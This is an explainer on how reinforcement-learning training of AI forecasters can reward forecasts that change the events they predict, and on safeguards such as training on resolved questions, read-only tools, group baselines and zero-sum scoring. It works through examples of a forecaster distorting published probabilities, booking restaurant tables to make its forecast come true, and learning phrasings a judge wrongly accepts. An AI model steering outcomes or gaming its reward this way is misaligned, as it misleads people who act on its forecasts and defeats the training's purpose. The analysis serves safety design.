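# Preventing AI forecasters from influencing the outcomes they are trained on

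## How forecasters are trained on outcomes, and how a forecast can change its outcome

An AI forecaster is a language model that estimates the probability of future events, such as a 30% chance that a team wins its next match. Developers now train these models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A forecaster's reward depends on what happened. If the team won, an attempt that ended with a forecast of 80% receives a higher reward than one that ended with 30%.

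AI forecasts have become good enough for people to act on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable on that benchmark from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. By September an AI had for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for amateurs and professionals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Some AI forecasts are public before the events are decided. For example, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from the political scientists at Bright Line Watch, gives probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies.

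If people read a forecast and act on it, they may change the event it predicts. The model's reward then depends on both how well it predicted and how it influenced the event. Whether training teaches the model to exploit that influence depends on details of the pipeline.

### One question through the pipeline

Thinking Machines, which sells a service for training language models, has published a training recipe called *Forecasting with RL*. One question in the recipe is whether Real Madrid will win a July 2025 football match against Paris Saint-Germain (PSG).

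Writing a question requires choosing an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. The recipe takes its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. This match yields three questions: whether PSG wins, whether Real Madrid wins and whether they tie. The prompt also sets the time of the forecast, shortly after noon (UTC) on 8 July, the day before the market closed.

The forecaster also needs evidence. The recipe supplies six background articles and doesn't allow searching. Mantic, a forecasting company that described its method in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, uses separate research agents to gather information beforehand and gives their findings to the model in training. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model itself search a date-restricted news archive, open articles and run code, so that training improves its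 research as well as its final forecast.

The model then reasons in writing and states a probability. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question, including the searches, reasoning and final probability.

The next, optional step is *release*, which means showing the forecast to anyone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An internal dashboard for a company's own traders counts as much as a public website. In the recipe, release could not affect the match, because the model produced its forecasts long after the match had ended.

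*Resolution* is determining how the question turned out, and the *resolver* is the person, program or model that does this. Real Madrid did not win, so the question resolved NO. The pipeline records NO as 0 and YES as 1.

The reward compares the forecast with that record. Most of these pipelines use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast that gave Real Madrid a 0.3 chance of winning scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, because the team didn't win. If it had won, the same forecast would have scored 0.49. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so developers flip the score's sign or subtract it from one.

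The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. A forecaster that believes an event is 30% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 0.3, 0.22 if it reports 0.2, and 0.30 if it reports 0. This guarantee holds only if the report cannot affect the event, because the calculation assumes the probability stays at 30% whatever the forecaster reports.

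The last stage is the weight update, which changes the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. The usual algorithm, *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), runs several rollouts on the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose four rollouts put Real Madrid at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Their Brier scores are 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.49, and the average is 0.195. The algorithm makes the text of the three better rollouts more likely and the text of the 0.7 rollout less likely, each in proportion to its distance from the average. If the model does its own research, that text includes its search queries and other tool calls. Mantic uses eight rollouts per question, and *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used four. The original version of GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, but forecasting pipelines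 tend to leave this step out. Dividing by the spread can pull the reported probabilities away from the true ones. Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that it can make a model overconfident on yes-or-no questions, and Ye and colleagues later extended their analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes.

In this small example, 128 training steps modestly improved the accuracy of the recipe's default model, lowering its average Brier score on later, unseen questions from about 0.200 to 0.171.

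### Past events, live events and two kinds of contamination

The match had finished before the model forecast it, so the recipe is an example of *resolved-question training*, which is training on events that had already happened when the model forecast them. Mantic also trained this way, on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. All of them postdate the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends, so the developers could look up the answers but the model had to predict them.

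In *live training*, the model makes its forecast before the event, and the pipeline adds the reward after the question resolves. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FutureWorld* with questions due to resolve the next day. *OpenForecaster*, an account of one training project, calls waiting on events that are truly in the future "too slow a feedback loop" for developers who need large amounts of data.

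Each kind of training is prone to a different fault, and the two are easy to confuse. *Leakage* occurs when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster too early. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The inputs may contain material from after the forecast date, or the model may have learned the answer in its original training. A match report from 10 July among the background articles would be leakage. *Influence* occurs when the forecaster affects the outcome. If a forecast published on 8 July had led Real Madrid's coach to change the line-up, and the change had altered the result, that would be influence.

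Training on resolved questions is exposed to leakage, because the answers already exist and a search tool may return them if it isn't carefully restricted. The model's forecasts can't influence these events, because they are already over. Han and colleagues rightly present the absence of leakage as an advantage of training on live questions, but a forecast can change the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Checking whether the model could have known the answer tests for leakage but not for this influence.

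Both faults can also improve the Brier score without improving the forecasts, so a good score alone cannot rule out either. Turtel and colleagues describe their setting as one where outcomes are independent of the model. That description is safe because their events are in the past and their resolver never sees the forecasts, but in live training independence is an assumption that somebody has to check.

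### Where influence can enter

An *influence channel* is any causal path from the forecaster's outputs or actions to the outcome that sets its reward. Such a path can start in three places.

The most familiar way a forecast can change its outcome is through its release. Suppose a website gives a 90% chance that a concert will sell out. Fans who had meant to wait buy their tickets that evening, and the concert sells out. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which an AI forecast of recession influences investors and so harms the economy. A released forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a warning of a traffic jam sends drivers down another road. A forecast influences an event if it changes the outcome in either direction, toward the prediction or away from it.

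A forecaster with access to tools can change an outcome even if nobody reads its forecast. Suppose it is asked whether a restaurant will be full on Friday and can use the booking system. It might check for free tables by reserving one or several, which would make the restaurant fuller. Xu and colleagues warn that broad tool permissions can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert. They are concerned with the damage an error does, but in live training the reward may also reinforce orders or reservations made during a rollout.

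Third, a forecast can influence the label, the 0 or 1 against which the pipeline scores it, without changing the event. Suppose a town asks whether its street festival will be "well attended", and the crowd turns out middling. The official who has to decide may remember that the forecaster said 95% and write down YES. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by using a separate language model as the resolver and showing it later news but never the forecasts. The resolver's mistakes then add noise to the rewards without biasing them towards the forecasts.

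A forecast can influence a market price more easily than the event itself. If a forecaster is trained on prices, a trader who acts on a released forecast can move the label within minutes, even if the event is an election months away that no forecast will sway. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* (Metal Ivy, 2026) describes training a model to predict first prices on the betting site Polymarket and later real-world resolutions, a switch made for reasons unrelated to influence.

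### An experiment with repeated predictions

There is little direct evidence on how far people change their behaviour to match an AI's predictions. Xu and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations do not yet establish such feedback in markets. The closest controlled test is a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory about choosing when someone has already predicted your choice. Naito and Shirado (2026) used it in four online studies, described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Study 4, in January 2026, followed 201 people through five rounds.

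In each round, participants could take Box B alone ("one-boxing") or both Box A and Box B ("two-boxing"). Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted one-boxing and nothing if it had predicted two-boxing. Participants learned the prediction and their winnings only at the end of each round. Naito and Shirado had fixed the predictions in advance. They randomly assigned 100 people to an "AI" that always predicted one-boxing and 101 to one that always predicted two-boxing, and told neither group that the predictions were fixed.

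Among people who were always predicted to one-box, the share who one-boxed held steady. Among those who were always predicted to two-box, that share fell each round, to 30.6% in the last. Across both groups, the share of choices that matched the prediction rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. This accuracy rose because people were changing their choices. The AI could not have learned anything about them, since its output never varied, but an observer who saw only the two accuracy figures might have thought it had.

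Naito and Shirado call this pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but learning from payoffs could also explain part of it. In the two-boxing group, Box B was empty every round, so one-boxers earned nothing and two-boxers earned a dollar. Anyone who learns from losing money would drift towards two-boxing, whatever they believed about the AI's powers. Participants also moved towards how people choose when no AI is involved. In the earlier Study 2, only 15.3% one-boxed when a random generator filled the box. Study 4 had no random-generator group that could separate these explanations.

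This game differs considerably from a published forecast of a public event. Each prediction concerned a participant's own choice, determined that participant's payoff, and appeared only after the choice was made, so people reacted to past predictions and never to a forecast of their current decision. An election or a recession depends on very many people, most of whom will never see the forecast and few of whom gain or lose money based on it. The experiment therefore does not estimate how much publishing a probability changes such an event. It also did not train a model, so it cannot show that training rewards influence. It does show, usefully for an auditor, that a predictor's measured accuracy can rise because people adapt to its predictions, even when the predictor itself does not change.

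### Six safeguards

Developers can close some of these channels in six ways, which differ a good deal in what they cost and what they leave open.

- They can train only on resolved questions, whose events no forecast can reach any more.
- They can screen out influenceable questions, meaning those whose outcome a released forecast could plausibly change.
- They can limit the forecaster's tools to reading, so that a rollout can look things up but cannot send, post, buy or book anything.
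- They can withhold live forecasts from everyone who could act on them, either for good or under an embargo that lifts once the question has resolved.
- They can withhold a random sample of forecasts and compute rewards from that sample alone, which leaves them free to release the rest.
- They can keep the model in training apart from the published model, so that the forecasts people read are never the ones that earn a reward.

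## Working out whether the training signal rewards influence

Even when a model's forecasts can change the events they predict, training teaches the model to change events only if rollouts that shift the event earn more reward, on average, than rollouts that simply predict it. A developer can work this out on paper from the scoring rule, the strength of the influence and how the algorithm turns scores into weight updates.

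### A linear model

Take the website whose high forecasts lead fans to buy concert tickets sooner. If the site publishes 0.30, the concert has a 0.30 chance of selling out. Call this probability q. If the site publishes some other forecast p, the probability becomes

φ = q + β(p − q).

*Influence strength*, β, is how far the event's probability moves per unit change in the released forecast. With β = 0.2, lowering the forecast by ten percentage points makes a sell-out two points less likely. Chan (2022) studied this model under the name "drift" in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Researchers call predictions "performative" when they affect what they predict.

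A forecast of 0.30 is a *fixed point*, which means that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. It is the honest answer, and a proper scoring rule ought to favour it. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is

φ(1 − φ) + (p − φ)².

The term φ(1 − φ) is the variance of the outcome. Even a forecaster that reports the exact probability receives this penalty on average, because the outcome is still uncertain. Variance is highest, at 0.25, for an event with even odds, and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. The term (p − φ)² is the error, the penalty for reporting a probability p that differs from the actual probability φ. Without influence, the variance is constant, so the forecaster can only reduce the error, by reporting the actual probability. With influence, it can also reduce the variance by making the event more predictable.

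In the concert example, the honest forecast scores 0.210, all of it variance. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.233. Publishing it lowers the chance of a sell-out to about 0.287, which reduces the variance to 0.204 and adds an error of 0.003, for a total of about 0.207. The forecaster therefore gets a better (lower) score by understating the chance of a sell-out by about five percentage points.

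Some small distortion improves the forecaster's expected score on almost any event, because the reduction in variance is proportional to the distortion, while the added error is proportional to its square. Publishing 0.29 instead of 0.30 reduces the variance by about 0.0008 and adds less than 0.0001 in error. The exception is an event with even odds, where the variance is at its peak and a small shift in either direction barely reduces it.

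The best-scoring forecast depends heavily on β. These are the values for q = 0.30:

| Influence strength β | Best-scoring forecast | Event's probability after release | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.329 | 0.294 | 0.209 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

A negative β means that raising the forecast probability of an event makes the event less likely, as when a traffic jam warning sends drivers down another road. The forecaster therefore gains by overstating the event's probability. If β is above one half, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 1.

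Weak influence also gives a weak training signal. At β = 0.2, the distortion improves the expected score by only 0.0027, while the score on a single question varies between 0.09 and 0.49 depending on the outcome. A developer would need roughly 4,700 independent questions to reduce the standard error of the average score to the size of that gain. At β = 0.4, the gain is 0.03, about as large as the total improvement from Thinking Machines' example recipe.

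### Why a different scoring rule does not fix it

Chan proved that under drift every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, fails to make the honest forecast the best one when the event's probability is anything other than 0, 0.5 or 1. The same is true in a second model, "reversion", in which extreme forecasts pull the event towards even odds. For example, supporters who read that their candidate is nearly certain to win may stay at home. In this model the forecaster gains by sounding less sure than it is. Chan also compared three common scoring rules numerically and found that the rule that keeps forecasts closest to honest depends on how people react to them, so a developer needs to know how people will react to pick the safest rule.

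Penalizing misreports reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an auditor imposes a penalty equal, on average, to the square of the gap between the forecast and q. By Chan's formula, the best forecast for the concert then rises from 0.233 to 0.275, and a penalty ten times as large raises it to 0.296. No finite penalty raises it to 0.30, because the penalty for a very small misreport is close to zero. The auditor would also need to know q, which the forecast was supposed to supply.

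*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond these two models to general smooth relations between a forecast and its event. It shows that if such a relation is drawn at random, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not a fixed point. It also shows that, under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the event's actual probability is at most β times the forecast's distance from 0.5, where β is now the steepest slope of the relation. In the concert example, the gap equals this limit, 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053. An auditor with a rough upper bound on β can use it to bound how dishonest the best-scoring forecast could be.

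On yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows an upper limit on β can do better with a specially designed rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build one whose best-scoring forecasts are as close to honest as the developer likes. The rule makes the penalty for error steep compared with the reward for influence at every point between 0 and 1, but the penalties become extremely uneven. With β = 0.2 in the linear model, an exponential rule that holds the error to 0.01 penalises a small misreport about 28 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half. Holding the error to 0.001 raises that ratio to about 300 trillion. A model trained on such a rule would learn almost nothing about forecasts in the lightly penalised part of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that every rule with a guarantee this tight has the same defect.

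With three or more outcomes, some error remains under any proper rule, and it grows at least in proportion to the influence. Roughly, this is because a yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, and a rule can penalise error steeply across that whole range. A forecast over three outcomes can also shift probability between outcomes while its expected score under honesty stays the same, and no rule can make the penalty steep enough in every direction at once. In simulations with five outcomes and random linear influence, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The remaining error matters in practice because some pipelines, including that of Ye and colleagues, train on questions with several options.

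Honesty also doesn't determine which forecast to give when an event has several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, because printing any one of them makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 at 10% and at 90%, but 0.24 at 60%. A forecaster choosing among these honest forecasts by score would avoid 60% but be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though a run is far more likely at 90%.

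### How the update rule can cancel the incentive

So far the forecaster has chosen whatever forecast gives the best expected score. Whether training leads to the same forecast depends on the algorithm. Suppose a developer adjusts the forecast p directly, moving it after each event in the direction that would have improved its score on the outcome that occurred. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this procedure settles on a fixed point. The procedure takes each outcome as given, so it ignores p's effect on the outcome.

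Reinforcement learning for language models works differently, because the model writes its probability as text after a long chain of sampled reasoning. Developers use *policy gradients*, which make an entire attempt more or less likely depending on the reward it received. If the attempt made the event more predictable, the reward includes that benefit. In their supplement, Oesterheld and colleagues split the slope of the expected score into an accuracy part and an influence part. The direct procedure follows only the accuracy part, while an ordinary policy gradient follows both and therefore moves toward 0.233 in the concert example.

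GRPO is a policy gradient, but it rewards each rollout relative to its group, which can remove the benefit of influence. The calculation below shows this for a pipeline that runs G rollouts on a question and releases one, chosen without regard to their content. The released rollout reports p and the others report q. The pipeline scores all of them against the same outcome, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread.

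The released rollout's expected Brier score is φ(1 − φ) + (p − φ)². Each of the others can expect φ(1 − φ) + (q − φ)², because release has changed the event for them as well. The variance is the same for everyone, so it cancels when the algorithm compares them. What remains is (q − φ)² − (p − φ)². In the linear model, φ lies β(p − q) away from q and (1 − β)(p − q) away from p, which makes the difference (2β − 1)(p − q)². The group average includes the released rollout itself, and this shrinks the result slightly. The released rollout's expected relative advantage is therefore

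(1 − 1/G)(2β − 1)(p − q)².

If β is below one half, this is negative for every p other than q. With eight rollouts and β = 0.2, a released forecast of 0.233 has an expected advantage of about −0.0023. Its expected score improves from 0.210 to 0.207, but the scores of the other seven, honest forecasts improve to 0.205. All eight are scored on the same event, which has become more predictable, and the honest forecasts are closer to its new probability. The algorithm therefore makes the distorted forecast less likely, even though it scored better than an honest forecast would have in its place.

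The result changes little if the other rollouts are not exactly at q. A rollout generally gains when its forecast is closer to φ than the other forecasts in its group, and when the group is tightly clustered, this pulls the forecasts towards q. If the pipeline releases the average of all G forecasts, each rollout moves the event by only β/G per unit, and the same formula applies with β/G in place of β.

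*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that fits this calculation. When one response affects the rewards of the others in its group, GRPO subtracts that effect from the response's own credit. In a group of size K, the effect on the others' total reward gets a weight of −1/(K − 1). The paper treats this as a flaw because it studies rewards for giving varied answers, where the subtraction pushes a model to repeat one answer. For a forecaster, the same subtraction removes the gain in credit from influence. The paper's proposed remedy, Team-GRPO, changes the weight to +1. In the concert example, it would credit the released rollout with the whole group's gain of 0.040, which is fifteen times the rollout's own gain. Developers who want more varied forecasts should not use Team-GRPO in live training with release.

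Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group average leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged for a proper score. Their proof assumes that the reports are independent of the outcome, which is true of the past events they train on. When forecasts are released and influence the outcome, the assumption fails and so does the conclusion. In the concert example, the released forecast of 0.233 gains 0.0027 over the honest forecast without the subtraction, but its advantage is negative once the group average is subtracted. The failure happens to help in this example, but the proof does not apply to a live pipeline.

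### What brings the incentive back

The cancellation depends on details that developers often change for other reasons. One is the *baseline*, the figure that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. The group average cancels the variance because it rises and falls with the shared outcome. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that is still widely used, usually subtracts a second network's estimate of the reward instead. Neither that estimate nor a running average over earlier questions depends on how the event turned out. With either as the baseline, the variance no longer cancels, and the forecast of 0.233 regains its full advantage of 0.0027 over the honest one.

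All rollouts in the group must also share the same outcome. If a model resolves a vaguely worded question separately for each rollout, and sees that rollout's forecast when it does, the forecast can influence its own label. The other rollouts don't share the benefit, so subtracting their average reward doesn't remove it.

Dividing by the spread of rewards also undoes the protection, because it causes the overconfidence described in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025). In the concert example, a rollout that forecasts 0.233 scores higher than others in its group that forecast 0.30 whenever the concert fails to sell out, which happens about 71% of the time. Normally, its larger losses when the concert sells out outweigh these small, frequent gains. Dividing by the spread makes every gain and loss the same size, so the rollout comes out ahead on average. Anyone auditing a pipeline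 for influence should check this setting first, because the distortion it causes can look similar to that of weak influence and be much larger.

The formula changes sign when β exceeds one half. The event's probability then moves more than halfway towards the released forecast, which leaves that forecast closer to the truth than the honest ones. The training signal therefore rewards any departure from q, in either direction. Influence this strong is implausible for a national election but quite possible inside a company. If managers cancel any project that the forecaster gives less than a 40% chance of finishing on time, a forecast of 1% leads to cancellation and so turns out almost perfectly accurate.

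The largest incentive comes from a rollout that acts on the world and then forecasts the result. Suppose the forecaster with access to a restaurant's booking system must forecast whether the restaurant will be full on Friday, and the chance is 0.3. One rollout books enough tables to raise the chance to 0.9 and reports 0.9, while its seven groupmates neither act nor notice, and report 0.3. The variance still cancels, but the acting rollout has no remaining error and each of the others has an error of 0.6² = 0.36. Its expected advantage is 7/8 of that, or 0.315, which is more than a hundred times the penalty on the distorted concert forecast. Subtracting the group average doesn't remove this incentive, because the rollout is more accurate than its groupmates about a world that it has changed.

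### Influence-seeking without a reward for it

A model may come to seek influence even if the expected update gives no credit for it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) identifies four ways this could happen.

Search is the most direct way for a model to find forecasts that score well by influencing the outcome. A model might compare possible forecasts by their expected scores and report the best one, either because its developers built it that way or because it learned to do so in training. Such a model does the calculation that the linear model lets us do on paper. Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is a fixed point, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%.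 The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to withhold the care. Its expected Brier score is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold (lower is better), but it leaves the patients with the higher death rate of 90%.

The other three routes don't require the model to make this calculation. Developers or markets may select among finished models by their scores. A model trained only on past events may behave differently once its forecasts can matter. And future developers may build powerful models without gradient updates, so an analysis of the gradient would not apply. A finding that the update rule is safe therefore covers only one way a forecaster could learn to steer events.

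### Forecasting each possible response

Some remedies leave forecasts able to influence outcomes and instead change what the forecaster predicts or how the pipeline scores it. One is to ask for *conditional forecasts*, which give a separate probability for each way that people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. No single forecast can be correct, because a high one prevents the infections and a low one allows them. A conditional forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does.

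This requires the condition to capture the forecast's whole effect on the event. If citizens also read the forecast and choose to stay home, the forecast affects infections by a route that "with or without distancing" leaves out. Boeken and colleagues proved that when a developer knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the event.

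Even then, ordinary scoring rewards a different kind of steering. Suppose a manager must choose between two projects and takes the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the manager chooses the first project, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If it instead reports 20% for the first project and 25% for the second, the manager chooses the second, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false forecast doesn't hurt the score because nobody finds out how the first project would have gone. Boeken and colleagues show that standard scoring rules cannot rule out this kind of steering in general.

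They discuss several ways round it, each with a demanding requirement:

- The pipeline can reward the forecaster with the value of the result to the decision-maker, so that both want the better project. Someone must then write down what every result is worth, and the model becomes an agent that pursues those results.
- The pipeline can estimate the variance and remove it from the score, leaving only the error. This needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same response, so it could suit a forecast about thousands of deliveries but not one about a single election.
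- The decision-maker can choose partly at random, and the pipeline can give more weight to scores from rarely chosen options. Every option must then have some chance of being chosen, including the bad ones, and the rarest options need a great deal of data.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson solves the manager's problem with *zero-sum joint scoring*. Two or more forecasters make conditional forecasts, and each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the manager to a more predictable project improves everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by it. Hudson proved that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this rule and that the manager always chooses the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

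Apart from the constant factor 1 − 1/G, this reward is the same as the relative advantage in GRPO without division by the spread. Hudson considers it unlikely that such an incentive for honesty would arise by accident, but a forecasting pipeline that uses this common setting already has half of the scheme and lacks only the conditional forecasts. Without them, a forecaster can still win by pulling the event towards its own forecast and away from its rivals', which is why the group average stops protecting against influence at β = 0.5.

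Hudson's proof also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than its rivals about the second project, it can expect to out-forecast them on that project, so it has a reason to steer the manager towards it. The manager must also follow a suitable decision rule, such as judging each option by the most favourable forecast it receives, and the list of options must be detailed. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasters can still influence which dish the diner orders.

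Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the training gradient run through the decision. Models with ordinary scoring became more accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards and less accurate about actions overall. Models with zero-sum scoring improved on both measures, and the decision-maker got better results. Zero-sum training also removed steering that a model had already learned. One version, which scored two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other, did this faster than just removing the incentive. The experiments did not involve language models or real events.

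### Scoring the research instead of the result

A developer can also remove the outcome from the reward. Chan suggested doing this for human experts by paying them a fixed salary and fining them for misreporting, but did not see how to fine an algorithm. One way to reward an algorithm without using the outcome is to have a language model grade its work. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained forecasters this way in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, using a grader that never saw how the events turned out.

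Their forecaster divides its research into segments and ends each one with a summary of its beliefs. The grader scores every segment on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and the accuracy of its summary. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth 0 to 2 points, and the average is scaled to give a reward between 0 and 1. Serious violations, such as invented facts or leaked outcomes, result in a reward of −1 instead. Because the reward doesn't depend on the outcome, the forecaster gets no reward for making an event more predictable, and the developer doesn't have to wait for questions to resolve.

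The method improved accuracy in tests. On 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench, the Brier score fell from 0.192 before this training to 0.151 with PPO and 0.176 with GRPO. On 126 questions from Polymarket, it fell from 0.162 to 0.147 with PPO and 0.160 with GRPO. PPO's baseline brings back the incentive to influence events when the reward depends on outcomes, but it does not do so here.

The weak point of grading process is that a forecaster can learn to write research that looks careful to the grading model without being better informed, and no outcome will correct this. Chai and colleagues also found that, in 150 rollouts on 30 live questions, leading models picked the right outcome about as often when the rollout had identifiable process errors as when it didn't. They take this as a reason not to rely on outcomes, but it equally suggests that process grades may be only loosely related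 to accuracy.

Making the marks a better guide to accuracy can bring back the reward for influence. Chai and colleagues prove that if a rubric is calibrated, meaning that its marks match a rollout's expected outcome-based reward, it produces the same average update as that reward with less noise. That update includes any credit for influence. A grader that predicts the final score would give high marks to the rollout that booked the tables, because that rollout is likely to be right. To withhold that credit, the rubric has to explicitly penalise acting on the event, which is not among the serious violations that Chai and colleagues list.

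## Training only on questions that have already resolved

Training only on resolved questions is the strongest single safeguard, because neither releasing a forecast nor using tools can change an event that is already over. The influence strength β is therefore zero, and developers don't have to estimate how readers would react to a forecast.

The protection also holds whatever algorithm updates the model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) got their most accurate forecasts from ReMax, which, like PPO, subtracts a learned estimate of the reward from the actual reward. Using ReMax in live training would reward influence if forecasts were released before their questions resolved, but it is harmless on past events because their outcomes are already fixed.

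The label also needs protection, because a forecast can still influence the resolver that assigns it. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver's weights stayed fixed and it never received the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues also generated every question and outcome before training began. An auditor can check this from timestamps, which should show that the pipeline stored each outcome before the first rollout on that question. Neither the date in the prompt nor the word "online" establishes that order. The 2025 paper calls its training "strictly online" because the model processed each question once, in date order, but the outcomes were already on record.

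Open-ended questions leave a small loophole, because a judge has to decide whether the forecaster's answer matches the stored one. OpenForecaster, for example, answers questions such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model as the judge during training and found it at least 95% accurate. The forecaster cannot change the stored answer, but it could in principle learn phrasings that the judge wrongly accepts.

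### A by-product of the need for speed

Developers adopted this method for reasons other than preventing influence. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built the collection of past questions and dated news that AlphaBet trains on because waiting for live questions to resolve makes training impractical. Chandak and colleagues also wanted more questions than prediction markets supply.

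The safety is a by-product, so a team could lose it without noticing, for instance by adding live questions when the old ones run out. *Future-as-Label* states that "deployment-time feedback loops are under active exploration" but "not evaluated" in the study, so its results don't show how a model behaves once people act on its forecasts. Training on past events also doesn't remove any influence that earlier published forecasts had on those events.

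### The procedure

1. Choose events that happened after the base model's knowledge cutoff, and preferably after its release.
2. Give each event a forecast date and freeze the evidence as it stood on that date.
3. Hide all later information from the model and from every tool it can use.
4. Have a separate person or system determine the outcomes, and store them before training.
5. Run the rollouts, score them against the stored outcomes and update the model.
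6. Test the model on questions with forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

Four systems that report scores before and after training show what this can achieve:

| System | Training data | Test questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 market questions and 100,000 synthetic ones | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
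| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 synthetic questions | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| *AlphaBet* | 1,028 market events, as 3,965 dated tasks | 230 market events, as 797 dated tasks | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Mantic | About 10,000 synthetic questions | A Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters | 38.6 points | 45.8 points |

The first three rows give Brier scores, where lower is better. AlphaBet's are larger because it sums the squared errors over all the options in a question, so its scale runs from 0 to 2. Mantic's points are a logarithmic score on which 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The 2025 result of 0.190 comes from averaging seven forecasts per question, and market prices scored 0.151 on the same questions.

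OpenForecaster trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 52,183 questions written from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. On 302 later questions, the model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters.

Of these tests, only the 2025 paper's follows the sixth step exactly. *Future-as-Label* separates training from testing by forecast date, with training forecasts up to 30 January 2025 and test forecasts from 1 February. Some of its events took weeks to resolve, so a training outcome could fall inside the test period. Mantic trained on questions running to December 2025 but tested on a tournament from the second quarter of that year. Questions about the autumn may have given the model information about what happened in the spring, which could account for some of its gain.

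### Keeping outcomes out of the evidence

The main hazard of training on resolved questions is leakage, and reinforcement learning makes it worse. If the model finds a page that reveals the outcome during one rollout, it gets a high reward and learns to look for such pages.

The model may have already learned the answer to a resolved question, because stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, the model did not identify a meeting, but it correctly answered 15 November when the prompt gave its cutoff as November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Still, only a model's release date sets a strict limit on what it could have learned.

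AlphaBet stays within that limit. Its base model, GLM-4.5-Air, came out on 28 July 2025, and the training forecasts start on 1 August. Chandak and colleagues were less strict. They trained Qwen3, which has no official cutoff, on events from January 2024 up to its release in April 2025. Some of those outcomes may have been in Qwen3's original training data.

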